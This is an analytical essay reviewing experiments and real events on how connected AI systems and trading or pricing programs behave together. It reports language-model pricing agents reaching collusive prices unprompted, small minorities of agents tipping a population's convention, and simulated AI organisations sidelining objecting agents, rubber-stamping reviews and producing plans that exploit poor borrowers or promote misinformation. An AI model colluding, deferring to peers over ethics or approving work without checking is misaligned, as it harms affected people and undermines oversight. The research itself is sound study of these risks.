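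$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

If $p$ is 99.9%, a right answer is 999 times as likely as a wrong one. Each extra vote in the required lead multiplies the odds in favour of the right answer by 999. The next table gives the chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves.

| Required lead | 99% of answers right | 99.9% of answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (take the first answer) | Effectively zero | Effectively zero |
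| 2 | Effectively zero | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | Over 99.99% |

The system solved the puzzle without a mistake. With a required lead of three, it needed a little over three million answers, about three times as many as answering each question once would have taken.

Voting works this well only if the steps are very small. If each agent had to make 10,000 moves at once, two agents would agree only if they got the whole sequence right, which would happen about once in 22,000 attempts. Most votes would be useless, so the cost would rise enormously.

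The mistakes also have to be largely independent. If copies of one model all make the same mistake, they will all vote for it, as in the earlier example of three agents checking an answer. Here the copies' mistakes were mostly random. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, no move was wrong both times. But a few positions were unusually difficult, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Throwing out suspicious answers reduced the number of moves where the first two votes were both wrong, which suggests that some of the mistakes were not independent.

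Few tasks are like this puzzle. Each move has one right answer, an agent needs very little information to find it, and a program can tell whether two answers match. Meyerson and colleagues also gave every agent the strategy, so none had to work out how to solve the puzzle. Processing standard tax returns might come close to these conditions. Planning a conference wouldn't, because there is no single right speaker to vote for and someone has to decide what the steps are. Meyerson and colleagues describe promising early tests in which agents also split up the task, but the task was multiplying large numbers, where the answer is easy to check.

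The researchers acknowledge that an ordinary program can also solve the Towers of Hanoi in a few lines of code. They chose the puzzle to test whether language models could carry out a long plan reliably. The result supports the capability claim in one respect, since a group of agents completed a task that no single answer from the model could. But working as a group let the agents complete a longer task without widening the range of tasks they could do, and all of them used the same model.

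The experiment is evidence against the oversight claim. Meyerson and colleagues argue that an agent with a tiny job and a limited view of the world is easier to audit and has less chance to collude with others. That seems reasonable when someone has already divided up the task and is responsible for all of it.

### A general planner with specialised models

An earlier system came closer to a network of narrow components. In *HuggingGPT*, Shen, Song and colleagues (2023) connected ChatGPT to models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. ChatGPT planned how to meet a request, chose models by reading their descriptions, ran them and summarised the results. For example, to describe a photograph aloud, it could send the picture to a model that writes captions, then send the caption to a model that produces speech.

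HuggingGPT's components had different abilities. Some models captioned images, others handled speech, and ChatGPT originally worked only with text, so the combination could do things that none of its members could do alone. Shen and colleagues reported impressive results on language, vision and speech tasks, and presented the system as a step towards AGI. But a general language model interpreted each request and decided what to do, so HuggingGPT shows that narrow models can extend a general model, but not that they can replace it.

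Since then, general models have learned to do much of this work themselves. Many can now read a chart or describe a photograph, so tasks that seemed to need several systems in 2023 may need only one model in 2026.

The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent successor with a different mix of components. Its two orchestrators, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, direct models such as Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The basic version, Fugu, chooses one model for each input. Sakana AI trained it by running every available model on a large collection of questions and teaching it which models did best.

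Fugu-Ultra writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step has an instruction, a model to carry it out and a list of the earlier results that the model may see. In training, a plan earned full reward if its final answer was right, half if the answer was wrong and nothing if the software couldn't read the plan. The developers had to limit what the models could see, because otherwise the later models followed the first one's approach and added little.

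Sakana AI compared Fugu-Ultra with those three models on 11 benchmarks. By the company's own figures, Fugu-Ultra beat the best of them on seven, tied on one and lost on three. Some wins were large, such as 73.7% against 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, while others were tiny, such as 50.0% against 49.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions.

Averaged over all 11 benchmarks, Fugu-Ultra scored 74.4% and the best single model, GPT-5.5, scored 70.5%. Using the best of the three models for each benchmark, with no teamwork, would have scored 72.8%. So more than half of Fugu-Ultra's advantage could come from knowing which model to use. The rest might come from cooperation, from choosing well for each question, or from other models in the pool. This is a crude average of very different tests, but it shows why a system that outscores each of its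 members hasn't necessarily benefited from cooperation between them.

Choosing the right model for a task is also difficult. Fugu scored 59.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, about ten points less than it would have scored by sending every task to Claude Opus 4.8. It did better on Terminal-Bench, where it switched between GPT-5.5 and Claude during a task, often using Claude for difficult debugging.

Another Sakana AI test is similar to what Drexler described when he suggested that AI research could be a service. Agents made 123 attempts to improve the training of a small language model, and Fugu-Ultra finished with an average error score of 0.9774, compared with 0.9781 for the best single model. Each system had only three runs, and the scores varied between runs by more than the difference between the averages. The test shows that agents can do this kind of work, but it is only weak evidence that a team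 does it better than a single model.

Sakana AI, which sells Fugu, measured Fugu's results itself and took rival models' scores from their developers where it could. The results for later versions have the same limitation. *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu* reports gains of up to 7.9 points after the company added newer models to the pool. For version 2.0, *Sakana Fugu multi-agent system as a model* reports the best or joint-best score on five of eight benchmarks, one of which the company designed.

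### Records that changed hands

Other combinations have set records, including Johan Land's system on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and Google's AI co-mathematician on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Newer models soon beat both records.

This result fits the patchwork hypothesis on a small scale, because a group reached a level of performance before any single model did. The pattern may continue, since developers can put each new model into a new group. But it is weak evidence that general capability will appear in a group first. If groups are only ever slightly ahead of the next model, it may not matter much which arrives first.

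Even ranking systems by score can be hard. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a corrected set of 43 problems that replaced the original 50. A system that solved 20 of the original problems would have scored 40%. If it had failed all seven of the removed problems, its score would rise to 46.5% with no change to the system. A new model's lead over an old record may therefore be smaller than it looks if the two scores come from different versions of the problem set.

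It's also unclear what counts as a single model. Sakana AI's launch announcement, *Sakana Fugu*, describes a multi-agent system that customers use as if it were one model. Google's Deep Think mode follows several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers. A comparison between one model and a team may therefore be a comparison between two teams, one of which is hidden from the customer.

The software around a model can matter more than any of this. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI can learn to play unfamiliar games. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported two scores for the model on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model remembers. This 37-point gap is far larger than any of Fugu-Ultra's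 leads over the best model in its team, so comparing a team with a single model means little unless both have equally good software.

### The missing test of narrow devices

Dividing up work can clearly help, particularly when the parts are separate and something can check the results. But every system in these experiments included a language model that could respond to almost any request, so they don't show whether narrow components could become general together without such a model.

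Kim and colleagues come closest to testing where a team's ability lies. In a smaller experiment on web research, they mixed strong and weak models in centralised teams. For all three model families, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one. With Anthropic's models, strong workers even did better under a weak orchestrator than under a strong one, scoring 42% against 32%.

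This is some evidence against the view that the orchestrator supplies most of a team's intelligence. But the weak orchestrators were models such as GPT-5 nano, which can still interpret an unfamiliar request and explain it to another model. The strong workers were also general models, so they may have made up for a poor plan, which a thermostat given a vague instruction can't do.

Some of the findings should still apply to simple devices. A long chain of sensors and motors fails if one link fails, whether or not it contains a language model. Voting can help if several devices measure the same thing, as when three smoke detectors monitor one room, but not if they do different jobs, like a lock and an electricity meter. The high overhead of conversation probably wouldn't carry over, because simple devices exchange short signals in a fixed format.

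A direct test would start with perhaps 50 narrow components, such as a speech recogniser, a route planner, a calendar and a timetabling program. The researchers would connect them before choosing tasks from many fields, so that nobody could design the connections to suit the tasks. They would then compare the network run by a coordinator that follows fixed rules, like the lookup table suggested earlier, with the same network run by a language model, and with a language model working alone.

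If the network handled most of the tasks under fixed rules, that would be strong evidence for the capability claim in its original form. If it handled them only with the language model in charge, and the model alone failed at many, the components would be useful tools for a system that was already fairly general. If the model did nearly as well alone, there would be little reason to connect the devices, at least for making them more intelligent.

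## Experiments on how connected systems behave

Economists have run experiments on pricing programs, which choose what to charge and can do nothing else. If two of them produce a result that nobody intended, no hidden general ability can explain it. These experiments don't support the capability claim, since two pricing programs can only set two prices. But they bear on the oversight claim, because any unintended result would arise even though each program was doing its job and each owner could switch it off.

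### High prices without an agreement

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) put two pricing programs in a simulated market. The programs sold similar products that each cost 1 to make. If each seller charges its most profitable price given what the other charges, both settle at about 1.47 and earn 0.22 per period. A company that owned both sellers would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.34 per period from each.

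The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error. Each kept a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$, the value of charging price $a$ after seeing the pair of prices $s$ in the previous period. With 15 possible prices per seller, there are 225 possible pairs and so 3,375 entries. After each period, the program updated one entry:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[\pi+\delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

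Here $\pi$ is the profit the program just earned, $s'$ is the new pair of prices, $\alpha$ sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and $\delta$ sets how much future profit counts. The program usually charged the price with the highest estimate, but it also tried random prices, often at first and then less and less.

To measure the extra profit, Calvano and colleagues used

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi_N}{\pi_M-\pi_N}$$

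where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit once the programs had settled, $\pi_N$ is the competitive profit and $\pi_M$ is what a single owner would earn. Competitive sellers score 0, and sellers that act like one company score 1. Two programs typically scored between 0.7 and 0.9. In the main version of the market, the score fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

A high score could just mean that the programs had failed to find a better price. So the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in the next period, and both prices then climbed back over several periods. The forced cut usually lost money overall.

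This can happen because a seller that cuts its price can lose more later than it gains at first. Suppose both sellers charge 1.92. The most profitable cut for one of them is to about 1.66, which raises its profit from 0.34 to 0.41 for one period. If both then charge the competitive price for a single period, that seller loses about 0.11, which is more than it gained. To respond this way, a program only needs a table that gives a low price the highest value after its rival has charged a low price. It doesn't need to send a message or represent an agreement. When Calvano and colleagues made the programs give little weight to future profit, most of the extra profit disappeared, as expected if the prospect of later losses discourages price cuts.

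A regulator could detect this behaviour by repeating the forced cut on copies of both programs. But neither company could run the test alone without a copy of its rival's program.

### The dispute over realistic markets

The programs learned slowly. In one typical setting they needed about 850,000 periods to settle, or 97 years for a shop that changed its price every hour. Calvano and colleagues suggested that companies could train their programs in a simulation before using them.

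*Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2022) tested trained pricing programs outside the setting they had learned in. Their high prices consistently broke down because each program had learned to deal with one particular rival. But high prices could survive the move if the programs had fewer strategies to choose from, so a company that bought a simpler program might be more likely to end up colluding.

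Economists also disagree about whether retaliation is what keeps prices high. A Q-learning program of this kind learns only about the price it has just charged. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) let programs also work out what they would have earned at other prices, and prices ended up much closer to the competitive level. In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, Abada and Lambin (2023) argue that some apparent collusion happens because programs stop experimenting too early.

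The cause of the high prices affects what happens as the programs improve. If the cause is poor learning, a better program will learn to profit by undercutting its rival, but if it is retaliation, a better program may retaliate more reliably. The forced price cut is good evidence that retaliation occurred in the original simulation, but the later work suggests that retaliation depends a lot on how the program is designed and which rival it faces.

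Language models weaken the objection about time, because they are already trained before they start setting prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had agents running on GPT-4 set prices. The agents reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred periods, although their instructions contained nothing about colluding. Small changes to the wording of the instructions affected how high prices went. In some of their notes to themselves, the agents wrote about avoiding a price war.

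In an experiment that Pierucci and colleagues cite, language-model agents chose how much to sell instead of what to charge. They learned to divide the market between them, again without instructions to collude. But language models have probably been trained on a lot of text about price wars, including the economics papers, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what a narrow program would learn on its own. Neither kind of simulation can show how often real sellers do this. That requires data from actual markets, such as petrol stations.

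### A convention that nobody chose

Competing pricing programs can end up cooperating. Groups of agents can also settle on a shared habit without any reason to prefer it over another, as people did with handshakes.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested this with 24 copies of a language model.

1. A program picks two agents at random and shows each the same ten letters in a different random order.
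2. Each agent chooses a letter without seeing the other's choice.
3. If the letters match, both agents gain points. If they don't, both lose points.
4. Each agent remembers its last five rounds, including what its partners chose, and the program picks another pair.

The instructions didn't mention a wider group or reward agreement across it, but the whole population still came to use a single letter. This took about 15 rounds, counted across the population, for three of the four models, and longer for Llama 2, the oldest. Populations of 200 also reached agreement at about the same speed.

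The convention was harmless, but populations settled on some letters much more often than others. To find the cause, Ashery and colleagues tested agents that had no memory yet. In the ten-letter game, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 agents showed no significant preference at that stage, but their populations still favoured particular letters, an effect the paper's title calls "collective bias".

A smaller game with only two letters, M and Q, shows where such a bias can come from. After one round, an agent nearly always kept a letter that had matched and switched away from one that hadn't. A difference between the letters appeared after two failures. Given one such history, an agent chose M with a probability of 0.848, but given the same history with M and Q swapped, it chose Q with a probability of only 0.451. If it had treated the letters alike, the two probabilities would have been equal.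 A small advantage like this grows because the more often agents choose a letter, the more often it matches.

So the individual agents did have a bias, but one that a test with an empty memory couldn't find. A tester could find it by giving a lone agent an invented history. The difficulty is knowing which history to invent. With ten letters, each round can go 100 ways, so five rounds give

$$100^5 = 10^{10}$$

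possible histories. The experiment is better evidence that component tests can easily miss something than that no component test could find it.

In *Emergent LLM Behaviors Are Observationally Equivalent to Data Leakage* (2025), Barrie and Törnberg object that the models may recognise the game from their training data and reproduce its well-known outcome. That could explain why the populations agreed at all, but it's harder to see how it would explain why two unfamiliar letters fared so differently.

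Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly the agents held to a convention. Once everyone used one letter, the researchers added a minority of agents that always chose the other. The rest of the population switched to the minority's letter if the minority exceeded a certain size, and otherwise kept the original one. Overturning the favoured letter took a larger minority than overturning the other letter. In similar experiments with people, the tipping point was about 25%.

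This is a worry for oversight, because someone who controlled only part of a population could change what all of it did. An overseer might also be able to use this effect by adding some well-behaved agents to a network without having authority over the rest. However, agents that handle money or follow rules may be harder to influence than agents choosing letters.

### Roles in a guessing game

Agreement is useful when everyone has to do the same thing, but many jobs require people to do different things. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used a game that agents fail if they all behave alike. Each agent guesses a whole number, and the guesses have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, don't know how many others there are, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

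Suppose the target is 300 and ten agents each guess 25. The total is 250, which is too low. If they all add 10, the total is 350, which is too high. If they then all subtract 10, they are back where they started, and they could repeat this forever. But if five agents stay at 25 and five move to 35, the total is exactly 300. Human groups often solve the game in roughly this way, with some people reacting to the feedback and others keeping the same guess.

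In a first set of 7,150 games with GPT-4.1, each extra agent reduced the odds of success by about 8%, so a group of 15 had a little over a third of the odds of a group of three. Raising the model's temperature from 0 to 1, which makes its output more random, increased the odds by about 50%, probably because randomness stops identical agents from all making the same move at once.

The main experiment used groups of ten agents and three kinds of instruction. Some agents got only the rules. Others also got a persona, with details such as a name, an occupation and a personality. A third set got a persona and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

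Riedl wanted to know whether a group was more than a collection of individuals, and used information theory to find out. The idea is that some facts can only be predicted from several parts at once. Suppose two agents each guess high or low at random, and the next total is too high only when they guessed the same way. Knowing one guess tells an observer nothing about the next total, while knowing both tells them everything. Riedl calls such joint information synergy. One of the tests for it is

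$$S = I(V_t;V_{t+1})-\sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

where $V_t$ is the group's error in round $t$, $X_{k,t}$ is agent $k$'s guess, and $I$ measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A positive $S$ means that the group's error predicts its next error better than the individual guesses do, even after adding up what each guess contributes. The test can miss synergy when the agents' guesses carry overlapping information, because the sum counts the overlap repeatedly, so Riedl also tested pairs and groups of three.

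A positive score can still arise by chance or from a shared rhythm. To check for this, Riedl shuffled the guesses between agents, which would destroy any stable roles, and separately shifted the guesses in time, which would destroy any coordination.

Groups given only the rules showed synergy over time but little sign of working together towards the target. Personas made agents differ from each other in stable ways, but these differences complemented each other and served the goal only when the agents were also told to think about the others.

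Nobody told any agent to guess high or hold still, but the clearest roles appeared after a person had given the agents different characters and told them to consider each other. The experiment is therefore better evidence that instructions affect how agents organise than that agents organise spontaneously. It's mildly encouraging for oversight, because someone who can see every agent's choices can measure how a group is coordinating, and whoever writes the prompts can change how it coordinates.

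Riedl doesn't claim that the groups were more capable than a single agent, and at this game they almost certainly weren't. The task is hard only because several agents share it. One agent could find a number between 1 and 1,000 in at most ten guesses by halving the range each time.

### Well-behaved agents in a badly behaved organisation

The agents in these games had no job that could hurt anyone. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, put agents into simulated workplaces and compared them with one agent that ran on the same model. (This is a different team from the one that built HuggingGPT.)

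In ten of the 12 tasks, a consultancy responded to a client that wanted to make more money in a way likely to harm someone. Shen and colleagues based each on a real penalty imposed by a US federal agency, such as the fines for cheating on car emissions tests. The consultancy's agents had jobs such as research director or web search intern, and communicated by email. A communication director wrote the final proposal.

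In the other two tasks, a project manager and several programmers built software. One program recommended news articles and had to attract as many views as possible while limiting misinformation. The other decided which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis and had to keep costs down without missing cases.

Seven language models graded each consultancy proposal from 1 to 7 on business value and on ethics, judging ethics by the constitution Anthropic wrote to describe how its Claude models should behave. The software tasks needed no judges because a program could count the views, misleading articles, costs and missed cases.

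With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better than single agents on business but worse on ethics. Their average ethics score on the ten consultancy tasks was 2.92 points lower, nearly half the largest possible gap of six points. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused more often, and refusals got high ethics scores. With refusals removed, the gap was still 2.27 points.

In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, by Shen, Zhu and colleagues, one client was a bank that earned most from poorer borrowers who kept refinancing or paid late fees. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics on this task. It typically refused to target vulnerable customers and proposed programmes to improve their finances. The AI organisation scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. One of its proposals was to find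 customers in low-income postal areas, sell them loans designed for refinancing after 18 months, and prepare documents to defend the plan to regulators.

### How the constraint gets lost

Part of the problem came from dividing the work. An agent that projected revenue or searched the web usually just answered its narrow question, and no agent had to weigh the whole plan. A single agent working alone had to read the full request, and it nearly always considered the ethics.

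The news software shows this most clearly. In one run, one agent wrote documentation that described a system for reducing misinformation. Another agent wrote the ranking code, which gave each article the score

$$0.7\times\text{misinformation}+0.3\times\text{confidence}$$

and put the highest scores first. The program therefore promoted the articles most likely to be false. Of its top 50 recommendations, 44 were misinformation, compared with ten for the single agent. It also got 4.1 million views to the single agent's 2.7 million. Neither program met the target of under 5% misinformation.

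This looks like a programming mistake that nobody caught and that happened to help the business score, so it would be misleading to call it a decision to put views ahead of honesty. Ordinary software testing might have found the mistake.

The consultancy's emails show that when some agents refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and passed their work to agents that were still contributing. The communication director then received material mainly from agents without objections, so refusals seldom reached the final proposal. In an organisation, an agent's refusal can therefore just remove it from the conversation, rather than stopping the whole job as it would if the agent were working alone.

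Even agents that stayed involved often softened their objections. When another agent proposed a harmful plan, they added a caveat or suggested a compliance record instead of rejecting the plan. Shen and colleagues attribute this to developers training agents to be helpful, with the agents then extending that helpfulness to each other.

Shen and colleagues report that remedies based on review didn't close the gap, but they give no figures, so it's hard to know how much those remedies narrowed it. In their software examples, reviewing agents tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own, which may be one reason the remedies failed. In one case, a programming agent asked another to approve a plan that increased misinformation. The second agent approved the plan even though it had written a more balanced algorithm itself.

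Shen and colleagues generated 90 consultancies of three to 16 agents, some with a strict hierarchy and others with none. The structure made little difference to the scores, which depended more on the share of agents instructed to ignore ethics. Adding a few of these agents to a well-behaved group lowered its ethics score without a proportionate gain for the business.

People might also give such instructions deliberately. In the sepsis task, single agents refused to discharge patients in danger even when their instructions allowed it, while organisations were more willing to discharge them. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt had concluded more broadly in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) that people can misuse models in combination even when each is safe on its own.

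### How far the result extends

The gap depends heavily on the model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, three months after Opus 4.1. The table shows how far organisations scored above or below single agents with each model. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
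| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |
| News recommendations | +0.087 | −0.142 | No significant change | No significant change |

On the consultancy and sepsis tasks, the newer model nearly closed the ethical gap between single agents and organisations, and it removed most of the organisations' business advantage. On the news task, it raised the ethics of both by about the same amount, so the gap remained. Shen and colleagues suspect that extra safety training explains the improvement, since Anthropic had specifically tested Opus 4.5 on agent tasks that involved email. The researchers didn't have the training details to confirm this.

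They also ran the consultancy with three other models. Claude Sonnet 4 also showed a large gap in ethics between organisations and single agents, but the two got similar business scores when nobody told the agents to ignore ethics. The two OpenAI models didn't show the pattern. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores both alone and in a group, and GPT-5 mini often failed to send emails in the right format, which made its organisations worse at business. The paper's title therefore describes some models from 2025 better than AI organisations in general.

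The grading also raises doubts because language models did it. To check their grades, Shen and colleagues asked people to rate 74 of the proposals without telling them which system had written each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave single agents 0.72 and organisations 0.38, while the models gave them 0.85 and 0.42. Both rated single agents higher, but the gap was somewhat smaller in the people's ratings. However, only one person rated each proposal, and none of the raters were specialists in ethics.

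The tasks were also designed to set profit against ethics. Graders scoring business value had to check that a proposal hadn't switched to a more ethical problem than the one the client had described. A single agent that offered the bank's customers financial advice could therefore lose business marks for the same choice that earned it a high ethics score. This weakens the claim that organisations are "more effective", though it doesn't explain why their ethics scores were lower. Most office work involves no such conflict, and we can't tell from the experiment how often one would arise.

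A different set of tests might also give a different result. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran 12 models on four safety benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked the models in a similar order (agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1). They also found that how safe an agent seems depends on how realistic the test environment is.

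Even with these limits, Shen and colleagues provide some of the most direct evidence that testing agents one at a time can give false reassurance. A company that tested a lone Opus 4.1 agent on the bank's request would have seen it refuse, and would have had little reason to expect the organisation's proposal. The evidence doesn't cover a network that nobody can stop, because one operator ran every agent in these organisations and could read all the emails, test the whole group before using it, and replace the model.

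## Records from markets, power grids and household devices

No single operator controlled the US stock market in 2010 or the German petrol market in 2017, so both resemble the networks in the oversight claim more closely than a simulated office does. The programs in both markets were narrow, as were the cameras and routers in a botnet that attacked websites in 2016 and the safety devices that disconnected power stations across Spain in 2025. All four networks did real harm, or probably did, but nobody can rerun the events with one thing changed.

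### The crash of 6 May 2010

The flash crash began in the market for the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. An investor who owns shares can sell E-minis to offset some of the loss if share prices fall.

Some automated trading programs split a big sale into small orders and place them gradually. High-frequency traders run programs that buy and sell within seconds and try never to hold much. Arbitrage programs compare markets, so if E-minis become cheaper than the shares they track, the programs buy E-minis and sell shares. All these programs could affect one another without sending messages, because each reacted to prices and volumes that the others had helped to produce.

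The main account of that afternoon is the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), in which staff at the two US regulators for futures and shares reconstructed the crash. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote its timeline at length. In Eastern time, the main events were:

1. At 2:32 p.m., on an already nervous day, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis worth about \$4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price and however little time the sale took.
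2. High-frequency traders and other investors bought the contracts at first. Arbitrage programs bought some too and sold shares, which passed the pressure on to the stock market.
3. Between 2:41 and 2:45:27, the E-mini fell by more than 5%. High-frequency traders were now selling the same contracts to each other, which the regulators called a "hot-potato" effect in a passage that Mother Jones (2010) reprinted. In 14 seconds they traded about 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to what they held, according to a news account in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010).
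4. By 2:45:28, the remaining orders to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic rule at the exchange, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), stopped E-mini trading for five seconds.
5. At 2:45:33 trading resumed. Prices steadied, and the E-mini soon began to recover.
6. Many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.
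7. By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to where it had been before the drop, and most shares had recovered too.

The 9% rule would normally have been sensible. High volume usually means plenty of buyers, so a program that sells more when volume is high should disturb the price less. But high-frequency traders can raise the volume just by reselling to each other.

A simple calculation shows how the two habits could reinforce each other. Suppose other business produces $V$ trades a minute, the program sells $s$ contracts a minute, and fast traders resell each of those $r$ times. If the program counts all of these trades, its sales settle where

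$$s = 0.09\,[V+(1+r)s] \quad\Rightarrow\quad s=\frac{0.09\,V}{1-0.09(1+r)}$$

With $V=10{,}000$ and no reselling, the program sells about 990 contracts a minute. If fast traders resell each contract five times, it sells about 1,960. With slightly more than ten resales per contract, the formula has no limit, and the program would sell faster and faster until it ran out of contracts. Real trading was much messier, but in this calculation the selling can accelerate without any fault in the program.

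The fund could have cancelled its order at any time. The exchange paused trading in the E-mini under a rule that applied when waiting orders would have moved the price by more than six index points at once. During the pause, traders could add, change or cancel orders but not complete a trade, which gave buyers time to return. The pause covered only that contract, which is partly why, within weeks, the SEC began planning pauses for individual shares.

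### The dispute over what caused it

The selling program does not fully explain the fall in prices. It had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45, and it kept selling under the same rule for several minutes after the pause, while prices were rising. The program therefore did much less harm once buyers had returned.

In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote that there was "no one culprit". He pointed to bad economic news from Europe, a shortage of buyers by mid-afternoon and the arbitrage that carried the shock from one market to others. CME Group, which owns the exchange, told regulators that its markets had "functioned properly" that day. That may be true of the exchange's own systems, but knowing that one component worked can reveal little about how the markets behaved together.

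Kirilenko and colleagues studied the fast traders more closely. They had records of every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before, including which account made it. They picked out accounts that traded often but kept returning to a small holding, then separated the most active of these, the high-frequency traders, from slower market makers.

Together, the fast traders and market makers never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. The market makers' trading pattern changed during the crash, but the fast traders' buying and selling followed price changes in the same way as on the earlier days. A regulator who had studied a fast trader's program on 5 May would therefore have seen much the same behaviour as on 6 May, and might have had no reason to worry.

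In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that the fast traders had contributed to the crash by trading ahead of slower participants, though they had not caused it. The regulators based part of the official account on an early draft of the paper, so the paper is not fully independent support for that account.

Other researchers disagreed even about basic facts. The data company Nanex argued that the fund's program had only offered contracts and waited for buyers. The economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that about half its orders were designed to trade immediately. They also suggested that the usual arbitrage between the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index may have broken down. Another group found unusual trading patterns hours before the sale began.

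In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, and alleged that these orders had helped cause the crash. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders, but his plea doesn't show how much of the fall he caused.

The authorities had moved fairly quickly. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists preliminary findings after 12 days, the main report after just under five months and recommendations the following February. Even so, researchers with a record of every trade couldn't agree on how much each participant had contributed, because removing one might have changed how the others behaved.

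### Pricing software at German petrol stations

People noticed the flash crash immediately. If the evidence is right, drivers at German petrol stations paid a few cents more per litre, but they had no way of telling why.

From about 2017, German petrol stations could buy software that set their prices automatically. Its sellers said that it learned from costs, sales, local conditions and rivals' prices, and that most customers let it run without human intervention. Rivals' prices were available because stations have had to report every price change to a public authority since 2013. The authority shares the data with websites and apps so that drivers can find cheap petrol.

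Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these prices to study what happened when stations adopted the software. No public record showed which stations had adopted it, so the economists inferred it from each station's pricing. They used three measures: how many times a day a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how fast it reacted to a rival. For each measure, they found the week with the sharpest change. If at least two of those weeks fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter.

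For example, a station might have changed its price four times a day for years, then suddenly switched to ten times a day and begun responding to rivals' price changes within minutes. About 30% of stations met the test, and most of these shifts came in mid-2017, when the software was becoming widely available.

The stations that bought software might also have differed in other ways. For example, an ambitious new manager might buy it and raise prices in the same month. The economists therefore predicted adoption from the share of a brand's other stations that had adopted, assuming that a brand's help or subsidies make adoption more likely regardless of who manages the station. This removes the effect of a single manager, but it would not remove the effect of a brand introducing software and a new pricing policy together.

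A station's margin is the gap between what it charges and what it pays for the petrol. The table shows how margins changed in local markets with one or two stations.

| Local market | Change in average margin |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No significant change |
| Two stations, one of which adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both of which adopt | About +38%, or 3.2 cents a litre |

Prices in markets where both stations adopted rose by about 4 cents a litre, or about €2 for a 50-litre tank.

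The increase seems to have come from the two programs together. If the software had just been better at predicting demand or wholesale costs, a station with no rivals should have benefited too, and so should one whose only rival still set prices by hand.

The timing also resembles learning, since margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted. Stations in these markets became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. The simulated sellers behaved similarly after a forced price cut.

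The evidence on price cuts is weaker than it looks, because the economists identified adopters of the software partly by their faster reactions to rivals. They would probably have found faster matching even if the software had no effect on competition. The difference between how adopters responded to price cuts and to price rises is more informative, since a program that simply reacted faster should have followed both.

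Two of the economists, Clark and Ershov (2023), described a revised version of the study in an article with the same main title. The revision used four signs of adoption, including how prices responded to crude oil and local weather. Only about 20% of stations now counted as adopters, a figure that depended a lot on the method. The average increase in margins was about 15%, up from 9% in the earlier version. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher if all of them adopted than if none did. Assad and colleagues published the study in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2024 and found the same main pattern, that margins in these small markets rose only if every station adopted.

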